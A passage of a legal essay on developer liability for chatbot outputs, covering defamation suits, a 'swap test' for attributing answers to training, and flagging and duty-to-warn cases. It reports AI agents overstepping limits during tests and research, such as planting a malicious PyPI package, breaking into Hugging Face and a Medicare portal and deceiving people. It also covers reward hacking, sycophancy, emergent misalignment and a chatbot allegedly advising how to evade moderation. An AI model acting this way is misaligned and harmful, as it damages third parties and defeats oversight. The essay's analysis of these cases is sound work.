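They had good reason to avoid the comparison, because an employer's liability normally starts with a wrong by the employee. In *Peterson*, the Minnesota court could hold Western Union liable for its New Ulm agent's malice because the agent was a person who could bear malice. No court has found that a chatbot can. In a claim that requires carelessness, a judge could ask whether a careful person would have given the same answer. The parent's answer about Marsh in request B would fail that test, since no careful clerk would invent a prison sentence. But comparing a chatbot to a person doesn't help the judge where the law requires a guilty state of mind.

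The comparison also works less well for a developer than for a deployer. An employer is responsible for what its staff do in the course of their work. A clinic's or an airline's chatbot has a fairly clear purpose, but a general-purpose chatbot will take on almost any task, and its instructions come largely from its user. In request C, the user who asks for a ruinous story about Marsh looks more like the employer than the developer does.

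### Defamation claims in American courts

OpenAI won the first major American defamation case over a chatbot's invention. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. ChatGPT falsely wrote that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling from a gun-rights group. Riehl soon found that this was wrong and did not publish it. Walters still sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge, Tracie Cason, ruled for the company without a trial.

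She gave several independent grounds. ChatGPT had warned Riehl about its limits, and no reasonable reader in his position would have taken the summary as fact. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent or had acted with "actual malice", which in American libel law means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. He had also suffered no harm. The ruling did not depend on a finding that Riehl or anyone else had supplied the words.

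*Walters v. OpenAI* seems to contradict the German decisions on warnings. The facts explain part of the difference, since Riehl had received specific warnings and checked the claim himself, while the Munich overview carried no warning. But the Hamm judges also rejected the general idea behind *Walters*, that people know to distrust a chatbot. They thought many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's because they expect machines to make fewer mistakes, and that a company that really expected its customers to distrust the chatbot would hardly have installed one.

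Robby Starbuck's case against Google is at an earlier stage than Walters's was when he lost. According to Claims Journal, Starbuck alleges that Google's earlier chatbot Bard falsely accused him of sexual assault, linked him to the white supremacist Richard Spencer and offered arguments for executing him. On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court let the case go forward. She acknowledged that the case opened "a new frontier for defamation law", but thought ordinary defamation precedents were enough to decide whether it could proceed.

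Starbuck also claims that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its AI, and says he learned this from the chatbot. Adams called the theory sensational. But before the parties had exchanged any evidence, she would not rule out that the AI can "review and understand its own programming". *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) connects the theory to the actual malice requirement. If Google had meant its chatbot to defame Starbuck, the difficulty that defeated Walters would largely disappear, and the accusations would be Google's speech in the fullest sense.

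Adams did not hold that a chatbot's account of its own design is reliable, and there are strong reasons to doubt that it is. A model generates explanations of itself by the same process as its other answers, without a list of its training decisions to draw on, and a user who keeps asking whether Google is biased may well get the answer he expects. Starbuck's position is also awkward, because he asks the court to accept Bard's statements about Google while maintaining that Bard made up crimes about him. Google's internal records would be much better evidence, and the ruling gives him a chance to ask for them.

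Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, has brought the American case most like the one in Munich. It alleges that Google's AI Overview told potential customers that the state attorney general had sued the company for deceptive practices. The case was pending in February, according to *Defamation by chatbot* (Baughman, 2026), which reports the company's allegation that the claim appeared nowhere on the internet, including in the sources the overview cited. Baughman argues that Section 230 therefore doesn't cover the overview. Her law firm has an interest in that argument because it represents Starbuck against Google, but the Munich judges took much the same view of invented claims.

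### Fault, proof and remedy

None of these courts accepted that a chatbot was a separate person responsible for its own words, and none treated a user who asked an honest question as the source of a false reply. Much of the difference in outcomes comes from what the plaintiffs asked for and what they had to prove.

The Munich publishers wanted an order telling Google to stop. A German court can grant one against whoever caused the wrong, regardless of fault, so the judges never had to decide whether Google had been careless. Walters wanted damages, for which American law requires fault, though he might have obtained an order in Munich. The publishers might have struggled in Georgia. Because of the First Amendment, American judges are also very reluctant to forbid speech before a trial, so a plaintiff there could not count on the quick remedy the publishers received.

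The burden of proof also differs. The Munich judges required Google to prove that the more damaging factual claims were true, and did not accept anonymous customer reviews as enough. An American plaintiff suing over a matter of public concern usually has to prove that the statement is false. This difference would matter little to Marsh, who can show that she has never been to prison, but more to a business accused of something vague, such as ignoring letters.

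An order to stop is also harder to obey when a model generates the text. A newspaper can decide not to print a sentence again, but Google's AI could generate the same accusation in new words. Aesthetify solved its problem by suppressing one word, with little effect on its customers. If a developer blocked a person's name in the same way, users might be unable to ask about her or anyone else with that name.

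California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. As DLA Piper explains, it prevents these defendants from arguing in a civil suit that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Aesthetify could not have made its main argument under that rule. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability. The statute would not have helped Walters, whose case failed because he could show neither fault nor harm.

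## How much of an answer comes from training

The Hamm judges took Aesthetify's success in stopping its chatbot's false answers as evidence of control. Customers could still ask the same question, so the change came from the company. The same reasoning gives a general test, which could be called a swap test. A researcher sends one request to several models, and any differences between the answers come from the companies that trained the models. The researcher then sends different requests to one model, and any differences come from the user.

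### Two models and two requests

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a researcher sends request A (the letter about Ellen Marsh, for correction) and request B ("Who is Ellen Marsh?") to models from two companies, with no system prompt or web search. She sends each request 100 times, because models choose words partly at random and any single answer is a poor guide. She then counts the answers that accuse Marsh of stealing.

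| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request A | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Request B | 30 of 100 | 2 of 100 |

Changing the model does not affect the answer to request A. If the researcher put another person's name in the letter, both models would return an accusation against that person. The accusation depends on the user's text, so it is the user's speech.

In request B, both models received the same four words from the parent, but model 1 accused Marsh in 30 of 100 runs and model 2 in only two. Luck is not a plausible explanation, since the true gap probably lies between 19 and 37 points. If model 2 is the standard, 28 of model 1's 30 accusations, or 93 per cent, are due to how its developer built it. Without a better model for comparison, the test can't show whether model 2's two accusations also came from how it was built, though the parent's question didn't contain them either.

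Model 2's developer has protected Marsh in the case of the parent's question but not in the case of her enemy's letter, because both models repeat an accusation that the user supplies.

The result depends on which models the researcher picks. Suppose a third company had trained its model to refuse to polish accusations against private people. That model would score 0 on request A, showing that better safeguards could have stopped the letter. That matters to what developers ought to do, but it doesn't mean the other two companies wrote the user's letter. The test can also understate the role of training. If both models accused Marsh 30 times in request B, the swap would show no difference, even though the user's question didn't contain the accusation. Kalai and colleagues' explanation of why models guess suggests that different companies' models share many faults of this kind.

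The test also gives rates, while Marsh has to deal with one particular answer. It can't show which step in training made the difference, because two companies' models differ in their text, their ratings and much else. To find that out, researchers change one part of training at a time. The test doesn't show what the developer intended either, since model 1 would score 30 whether its developer had set out to defame bookkeepers or had only rewarded confident guessing.

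Whether an answer is the developer's own conduct depends partly on what the developer intended. Developers choose some of their models' dispositions, notice others they didn't intend, and don't foresee the rest.

### What developers choose

Dispositions that match a developer's behaviour specification are the most likely to count as chosen. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) examines how far such documents determine a model's answers. Zhang and colleagues randomly paired values from a list of more than 3,000 that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, then had AI models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user about to address a board asks for a punchy paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs.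 The researchers gave more than 300,000 requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and had another model score each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value.

At least two models differed significantly on over 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000. Some differences corresponded to the company that developed the model. Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, Gemini models emphasised emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok favoured efficiency. The same request sent to a different company's model therefore gets an answer with somewhat different priorities, as the comparison between training and editing would predict.

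But models from the same company diverged too. OpenAI trained all five of its models in the study to follow the *Model Spec*, and their answers still differed sharply on 26,295 requests. Zhang and colleagues gave three models the whole *Model Spec* and took a majority vote on whether each answer complied. All five OpenAI models passed on 76.1 per cent of a random sample of requests. On a sample where their answers differed sharply, all five passed on only 17.9 per cent of requests and all five failed on 5.1 per cent. The three judges' readings of the document often differed. Their agreement was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. These figures overstate how often models break their specification in ordinary use, because the researchers made the requests hard on purpose. They also come from 2025 models, and newer ones have since been released.

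Developers don't necessarily choose the behaviors their models consistently show. All five OpenAI models in the study refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues think this broke the *Model Spec*, which says that no topic is off limits and, in a similar example, tells the model to write a tobacco company's business plan without moral comment. OpenAI could reply that the *Model Spec* also requires factual accuracy. Either way, the matching refusals don't show that anyone at OpenAI decided the models should refuse.

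Political leanings are even harder to trace to a decision. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) studied 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. They asked each model about 3,991 political figures in whichever of the six official United Nations languages it supported. Models answer direct questions about their opinions inconsistently, so the researchers began with a neutral request, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." They then gave the description to the same model in a new conversation and asked it to judge, on a five-point scale, what the writer probably thought of the person.

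Western models were relatively favourable to figures associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. American models answering in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists higher than Chinese models answering in Chinese did, while the Chinese models gave higher ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. American models also differed from one another on progressive values.

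That contrast between Chinese and American models changes both the model and the language, so it exaggerates what the companies contributed. When Buyl and colleagues kept the model and changed only the language, the assessments also shifted, so users influence a model's politics by writing in Russian or in French. Each model also graded its own description, so some of the variation may come from the grading.

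In *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, a report on the journal version of the research, Dolan (2026) describes models as adopting the perspectives of the companies and countries that build them. The evidence supports a resemblance, but a company could produce one unintentionally by collecting text in its own language. *It's the humans, not the data* (Bladon, 2026) makes that explanation less likely because it traces geopolitical bias to post-training rather than to the collected text. It also finds that the language of the request amplifies the bias.

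Some chosen behaviour comes from instructions rather than training. Grok's 2025 remarks about a "white genocide" came from its system prompt, where a few lines of instructions changed the answers that the same model gave to the same request. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. In July of that year Grok praised Hitler in public posts, and xAI again blamed instructions outside the underlying model. The Minnesota judges in *Peterson* held Western Union liable for its agent's malice, so the defence that an employee acted without permission would not have persuaded them.

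For a written rule that the model follows, such as the ban on instructions for chemical weapons, "the developer's own conduct" is a fair description. The best case against extending it to a model's politics is that a developer may deliberately teach one narrow stance and get a broad ideology as an unintended side effect. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) examines this effect in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. It would be a stretch to say that a company that chose the narrow stance also chose its model's stance on Edward Snowden, unless its records showed that someone had wanted that result.

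### A fault that testers noticed

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* discourages flattery, so OpenAI had not chosen that trait.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an April update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. During post-training, OpenAI scores the model's draft answers on several measures, including accuracy, safety and whether users like them, and the weight of each measure shapes the result. The update added a measure based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but together they seem to have weakened the main measure, which had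 been limiting flattery. The new measure probably added to the problem, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI had no release test for flattery. Some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they worried mostly about tone and style and didn't name flattery. OpenAI followed the users' approval over the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call". It completed the release on Friday, changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

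OpenAI's restoration of the old version was an unplanned swap test. Roughly the same people made roughly the same requests, and the new version flattered them while the old one gave more balanced answers. OpenAI's account gives no rates, so it doesn't show how much more often the new version flattered people, but there is little doubt that the change came from the developer's side rather than the users'.

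OpenAI could argue that its users were responsible, because they pressed the feedback buttons and preferred the flattering version in the trial, while OpenAI had written in its own document that the model should not flatter. On this argument, the update expressed the taste of ChatGPT's users, as a bestseller list expresses the taste of readers and not the bookshop's.

It is a reasonable argument about where the flattery came from, but OpenAI, not its users, decided that the ratings would train the model and how much they would count. It then released the update despite its testers' doubts. Those decisions were OpenAI's own conduct, and any one flattering sentence is better described as a result of them. The difference may not matter much to someone who quit a job on ChatGPT's encouragement, since they could complain about the decisions without proving that OpenAI meant the sentence.

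### Harm that nobody foresaw

In 2025 a group led by Jan Betley fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming. Fortune (2025) reported that they supported Nazi ideology, endorsed self-harm and recommended that AI enslave humans. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that Betley's group found 20 per cent of answers misaligned on eight questions the group had selected, and 6 per cent on 48 questions it had fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better guide, because selected questions are likely to be the ones that show an effect. When the group fine-tuned models on the same flawed code but presented it as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the code alone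 had not caused it.

This is a much cleaner swap test than a comparison between two companies' products, because the model and the questions stayed the same and only the 6,000 examples changed.

Researchers disagree about why training a model on a narrow task, such as writing dangerous code, can change its behaviour more broadly. On one account, the model treats its training examples as evidence about the kind of author it is imitating. Someone who quietly writes dangerous code is probably careless or malicious in other ways, so the model comes to answer everything as such a person would. On another account, the broader change is a side effect of adjusting the model's internal numbers for the narrow task, because some of those numbers also affect unrelated behaviour.

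*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested these accounts on one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. It found that the pattern of internal activity behind the broad misbehaviour, a sort of character, was in the model before fine-tuning. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) regards the question as open, because earlier studies used different data, models and training methods and can't be compared. It also measures eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, because a single rate doesn't show what has gone wrong. Earlier work found that training on insecure code tends to produce models that seek control and violate privacy, while training on incorrect advice produces models that recommend harmful things.

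The effect also occurs with training data other than code and in models from more than one company. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) lists studies that produced it with bad medical advice and with examples of cheating on tasks. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. Adjusting the model's internal activity to make it more honest roughly halved that rate.

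Further training does not reliably repair the damage, either. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then, as a developer might to fix the problem, on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Misalignment fell substantially on standard tests, but some of it returned, at a low rate, when a system prompt about coding brought back the setting of the original examples. A developer could therefore pass its model as safe and still sell one that sometimes misbehaves when customers use it to program.

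The swap test gives its clearest result for emergent misalignment, yet this is also the case where "the developer's own conduct" least fairly describes what the model says. The training examples changed the model, so whoever chose them caused the change. But no one in Betley's group was trying to teach admiration for dictators, and researchers still can't explain how the effect spread beyond what the examples taught. If the bad character was already in the model, it presumably came from pretraining, and so from text written by strangers. The mother in Salib's comparison has a much closer connection to her child's words than Betley's group has to the model's praise of dictators.

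The argument that a developer could not have foreseen the harm has become weaker since 2025. A developer that trains on bad examples can still claim that it could not predict which harm would follow, but not that broad harm was unimaginable. If a deployer fine-tuned the model, the developer supplied the model that went wrong, but the deployer made the mistake. In either case, the complaint is that the company chose its examples carelessly and failed to test the result, which doesn't require anyone to believe that it favours enslaving humans.

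### Acts that no user asked for

Models that act as agents have also done serious things that nobody asked them to do. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security tests. Anthropic later found a fourth incident. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a mock system and retrieve hidden information. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error in the test environment, built by an outside partner, gave them a real connection.

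The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. It found a disposable e-mail address, registered an account with PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from, and uploaded three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target, which had nearly the same name, then downloaded user records and deleted an account.

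In July, Anthropic described these cases as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in its September assessment. It now thinks the models read the evidence in whatever way let them continue and were reckless about the harm.

Anthropic was able to run both halves of the swap test on its own incidents. Its researchers stopped each of three recordings just before the model did something harmful and let nine models choose the next step. In Mythos 5's recording, Mythos 5 held back only about 23 per cent of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always did. But Opus 5 almost never held back in the recording of an unreleased research model, so newer models were not always safer. The test also had models continue another model's work, and for only a single step.

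Anthropic then built a simulated exercise that models could begin from scratch. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or deceiving a person, in 82 per cent of runs. Opus 5 did so in 31 per cent and Claude Mythos 5.1, a later version, in 33 per cent. The exercise was the same for all three, so the gap of about 50 points comes from differences in training. The rates are probably higher than they would be in real use, because the software running the exercise was designed to provoke bad behaviour, and this time the models were also right that nothing was real.

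Changing the instructions made an even bigger difference to Opus 4.7. In replays of its incident, it acted against the real company's site about 69 per cent of the time. When it saw a registration record showing that the business was genuine and years old, it still did so about 67 per cent of the time. A banner on the site forbidding access cut the rate to about 23 per cent, and a note from the operator forbidding access cut it to zero. The original prompt had not specified which systems the model could attack. Much of the cause for Opus 4.7 was therefore in the request, which came from Anthropic's own test and not from a customer.

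Anthropic couldn't find a single cause in Mythos 5's training, but it regrets one decision. It had trained two versions of the model. One practised on impossible tasks for which the only rewarded response was to accept failure. The other skipped these exercises and learned not to ask unnecessary questions. Anthropic released the second version because employees found it much more usable, although tests suggested that it was slightly worse aligned, within the usual variation. In a later experiment, researchers went back to a point midway through Mythos 5's training and continued with a wider set of such exercises. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, compared with 4.1 for the released model. OpenAI similarly released a version of GPT-4o that people liked using, despite a faint warning.

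In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's investigation concluded that training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour involved. In one training run, agents whose tools were missing or broken increasingly learned to exploit weaknesses in their surroundings, and some earned rewards for it. One agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and got credit for success.

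An experiment by Anthropic supports this explanation. It tested eight released Claude models in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, and none carried out the attack. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that the company had deliberately trained to be more willing to cheat carried it out in 38 per cent of runs.

In comments to the Science Media Centre, Albert Zomaya, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, objected to describing such an agent as "going rogue" because the phrase implies that it has a mind or motive of its own, but people had given it a difficult security task and removed some of the usual restrictions. His objection suggests that "the developer's own conduct" is roughly the right description. These companies trained the models, set the tasks and ran the tests, so there was no user to share the responsibility. The Ninth Circuit's ruling for Perplexity treated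 an agent as the tool of the person using it, and that reasoning would also point to the developer here, because the developer was using the agent.

The best argument against holding the companies responsible is that they had asked for something different. Anthropic's prompts described a closed exercise. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, and a fault in the test software kept it going until it attacked a stranger's machine. If a locksmith's apprentice practises on a dummy safe and then robs the bank next door, people say that the apprentice robbed the bank. The federal hacking law punishes only intentional access, and nobody at Anthropic intended any. That is a good defence to a charge of hacking, but a much weaker answer to a complaint that Anthropic ran a dangerous exercise without checking that it was closed off. Unlike the apprentice, a model can't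 be sued in the company's place.

The breach of an Australian government website is harder for a developer to explain, because the task did not involve security. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents that a minister tabled in parliament. On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from a national health institute, it turned to the statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without a password.

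The agent retrieved both public and non-public files, as *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) also reports. OpenAI told the Australian authorities that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes other incidents involving financial, medical and government data.

A request to research medical spending doesn't call for a break-in, just as the question "Who is Ellen Marsh?" doesn't call for an accusation. So OpenAI can't defend its model here by saying it was only doing a hacking exercise too eagerly. Replaying the assignment on other models, as Anthropic did with its recordings, would show whether they too would have broken in or settled for the published statistics.

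## What the developer knows

A developer that never chose a harmful answer may still have known that one was likely. Under section 612 of the *Restatement of Torts*, a telegraph company could lose its excuse because of what the agent who handled the message knew or had reason to know.

That agent was one person reading one form. A developer can learn about harm from conversations that its software flags for staff, from complaints about false answers, and from its own tests of what the model tends to do. The telegraph and telephone cases are a fairly good guide to what a developer knows from a single conversation or complaint, but a poor guide to what it knows about the model's tendencies, because a telegraph or telephone line has no tendency to produce particular statements.

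### The clerk and the scanner

Large chatbot services commonly check messages with a classifier, a program that scores how likely each message is to involve, say, violence or self-harm and flags those above some threshold. The Decoder reports that when users express an intent to harm, OpenAI sends the conversation to human reviewers, who can bring in the police if they see an immediate risk of serious physical harm.

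Judge Magruder excused Western Union in *O'Brien* partly because its clerks had no time to think about each message. Software can examine every message even at high volume, though volume still limits how many a person can read afterwards. Magruder's concern about delay mostly no longer applies either, because a classifier takes a fraction of a second and the model has to process the whole request before answering anyway.

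The clerk and the scanner differ most in memory. In *Lesesne*, the Fourth Circuit did not expect Western Union's many clerks to remember a customer's earlier telegrams. A chatbot service can store conversations by account, and software can count an account's flags and detect when they become more frequent. Courts therefore shouldn't extend the rule to chatbots, except when a user comes back under another name.

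The telegraph clerk had some advantage in judging context, since the operator in *Paton* could see that the sender was a stranger. A classifier has only text, and a novelist's draft can look much like a murderer's plan. But the classifier may have months of text to go on, and the chatbot can ask what a question is for, which Judge Lochren thought a telegraph clerk had no right to do.

### What a flag is worth

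The lawsuit *Raine v. OpenAI* raises the question of whether a developer knows what its software has flagged if no person acts on the flag. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI in a state court in San Francisco. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence. It also alleges that the flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than twenty a week by April, and that OpenAI never stopped the conversations.

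In its reply that November, OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that Raine had broken its terms of use. The terms barred people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and barred anyone from bypassing its safeguards or using it for self-harm. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

The user's breach of the terms may affect how a court divides the blame, but it is a weak argument that the developer didn't know. If the terms forbid conversations about self-harm, a flag for self-harm is a sign that someone is breaking them.

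OpenAI could make a better argument from *O'Brien*. Magruder asked what the clerk "happened to know", and no employee knows a score that is merely stored in a database. But section 612 also covers "reason to know", and a company that installs a detector has some reason to know what it detects, even if no employee looks at the results.

The problem with the hotel comparison is that nearly all of a chatbot company's alarms could be false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service handles 100 million conversations a day, and 100 of them come from people who will go on to commit serious violence. Its classifier catches 99 per cent of those and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest, which produces 99 correct flags and about 100,000 false ones. Reading them at five minutes each would take more than a thousand full-time reviewers. If the reviewers dismiss 99 per cent of the false flags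 and mistakenly dismiss a tenth of the correct ones, the police receive about 1,090 reports a day, of which 89 are justified and the rest concern people who wrote a short story, made a joke or had a bad night.

So one flag hardly shows knowledge. Several hundred on one account are better evidence, but they aren't independent of each other, since a novelist writing about suicide could set off the classifier every day. They still give the company good reason to have someone read the conversation. A fair reading of "reason to know" would treat the company as knowing whatever that reviewer would have seen. What a reviewer would have seen in the Raines' case is a question for a court.

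### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother, her half-brother, five students and a teacher, and then herself, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI's misuse-detection systems had flagged her account in June 2025, and that the company banned it without referring her to the police. Fortune (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, adds that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities and decided against it because her activity didn't meet the company's criteria for an imminent threat. After the shooting, OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town.

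The employees' conclusions are in dispute. Families of seven victims sued in April, and thirty more people who had been at the school sued in September. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege OpenAI's investigators judged the conversations "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the police. The September complaints allege that the public relations team overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said it was untrue that public relations played any part. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) reports that British Columbia has also sued and asserts that a single phone call to the police could have prevented the deaths.

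False alarms are a much weaker excuse here than in *Raine*, because employees had already picked out this conversation and argued about it. But they did not necessarily know about a crime. As far as the reports show, they knew that a user had described gun violence over several days. None of the reports mentions a date or a place.

The carrier cases help OpenAI because they required a clerk to refuse a telegram he knew was wrongful, but none required him to warn the person it concerned. OpenAI refused this customer by banning her account. She then opened another, which OpenAI says it didn't discover until after the shooting.

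A duty to warn would need another source, and the obvious one is *Tarasoff*, a 1976 case in which the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist must take reasonable care to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. OpenAI's motion to dismiss the lawsuits became public in December. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI denies in the motion that it has a therapist's duty, which it describes as covering threats against "a readily identifiable person". That is a serious objection, because a therapist knows the patient, is trained to judge danger and sees few enough people to think about each of them. But many users confide in ChatGPT much as they would in a therapist, and OpenAI had staff whose job was to assess threats.

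OpenAI also says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, and it accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. These figures are good evidence that the safeguards often worked. They also suggest that OpenAI's own model repeatedly identified requests it shouldn't answer, which makes it harder to maintain that nothing stood out. Refusals aren't automatically sent to a human reviewer, so the figures show what OpenAI's staff could have learned from its systems, but not what they knew. *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT had also told her how to avoid OpenAI's moderation and how to make a 3D-printed gun. If so, OpenAI did more for her than the platforms in *Taamneh* did for ISIS.

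### The privacy objection

The law required telegraph employees to keep messages secret, whereas a rule that makes developers liable for what they know would push them to read and report more of what users write. A teenager who expects ChatGPT to call the police may not tell it that he is thinking of hurting himself. He would avoid the risk of bad advice, but he would also miss the advice to seek help.

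This objection carries more weight against reporting than against scanning, which already happens. It also weakens once someone has died and the question is what the company knew. In *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, Weichel (2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general complained that OpenAI would not give the province the conversations. In the lawsuits, OpenAI wanted to keep the quoted passages sealed. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (IT之家, 2026), it cited privacy, the continuing police investigation and the Stored Communications Act, a US federal law that limits what providers may disclose about their customers' messages. Judge Jacqueline Corley answered that neither the Canadian police nor any other government agency in British Columbia had asked for secrecy, and she ordered the conversations released with a few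 redactions.

### Ordinary answers to a dangerous person

Two people were killed near the Student Union at Florida State University shortly before lunch in an April 2025 shooting. The widow of one of them alleges that the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, had asked ChatGPT when the building was busiest, PBS reports. Ikner has pleaded not guilty. KSL's *Lawsuit blames ChatGPT maker OpenAI for helping plan a school shooting* reports that the chatbot also allegedly advised on the weapon, and that OpenAI says ChatGPT gave him publicly available information.

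That answer is reasonable but incomplete. Knowing the busiest hour at a student building is useful to anyone meeting a friend there for lunch, and who composed the sentence doesn't make sharing it wrong. If telling Ikner was wrong, it was because of what else he had said, so knowledge matters more than authorship in this case.

OpenAI asked a federal court in September 2026 to dismiss the widow's suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow replied in October that free speech was no defense. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. A survivor, Reese Gourley, filed a second suit in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

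*Rice v. Paladin* (1997) helps the widow on free speech. The Fourth Circuit let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for that stage of the case, that it knew and intended that criminals would use the book. The court held that the First Amendment did not protect help given with that knowledge and intent. But the precedent depends on both, so arguing that it could not have known is a better defence for OpenAI than arguing that the output was speech.

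The strength of the widow's claim depends on what counts as knowing. As PBS describes it, she claims that OpenAI should have built guardrails to tell someone that police might need to investigate "a specific plan for imminent harm to the public". That allegation concerns a system OpenAI didn't build. In *Tumbler Ridge* the plaintiffs allege that people received a warning and set it aside, which is much closer to what the telegraph cases meant by knowledge. Under Magruder's reading of section 612, the widow would probably lose on this point. Under the Fourth Circuit's reading, she could argue that the text of the conversation was itself reason to know, as the abusive tone of the telegram about Lesesne was.

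### After a complaint

Suppose Ellen Marsh learns what the model told the parent in request B and sends the developer a copy with proof that she has never been to prison. The developer now knows of one false statement about one person.

Bishop Anderson gave New York Telephone much the same notice, but he lost because the company played no part in making Jackson's recordings. A developer can't say that about a sentence its own model composed. Its only possible excuse is the telegraph companies' privilege, and Marsh's letter weakens that excuse by giving the developer reason to know that the accusation is wrong. So the carrier cases do cover this kind of knowledge, and they favour Marsh.

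Justice Witmer objected that a carrier can't tell which side is lying. That was a good objection in *Anderson*, where each side had supporters, but nobody vouches for the accusation against Marsh. The developer can look for a source, and if there is none, it loses nothing by believing her. People with real criminal convictions will send similar letters, but a search of court records should usually reveal the convictions. Vague accusations, such as the bad business practices alleged in Munich, are harder to check.

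A developer might also object that its model writes a new answer each time, so the next accusation will be a different statement. This shouldn't count for much, because a newspaper that learns its story is false can't print it again in other words.

In request A, though, Marsh's complaint is a weaker reason to hold the developer responsible. Her enemy could send his letter for correction a week after she complained, and software could in principle match her name against a list of complaints. The developer could then no longer rely on *Lesesne* to excuse its forgetting. But the dispute has two sides, as in *Anderson*, and he may have evidence the developer has never seen. He also gets back only his own accusation, so a developer that corrects the commas after hearing from Marsh has contributed very little to the harm.

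### A tendency on record

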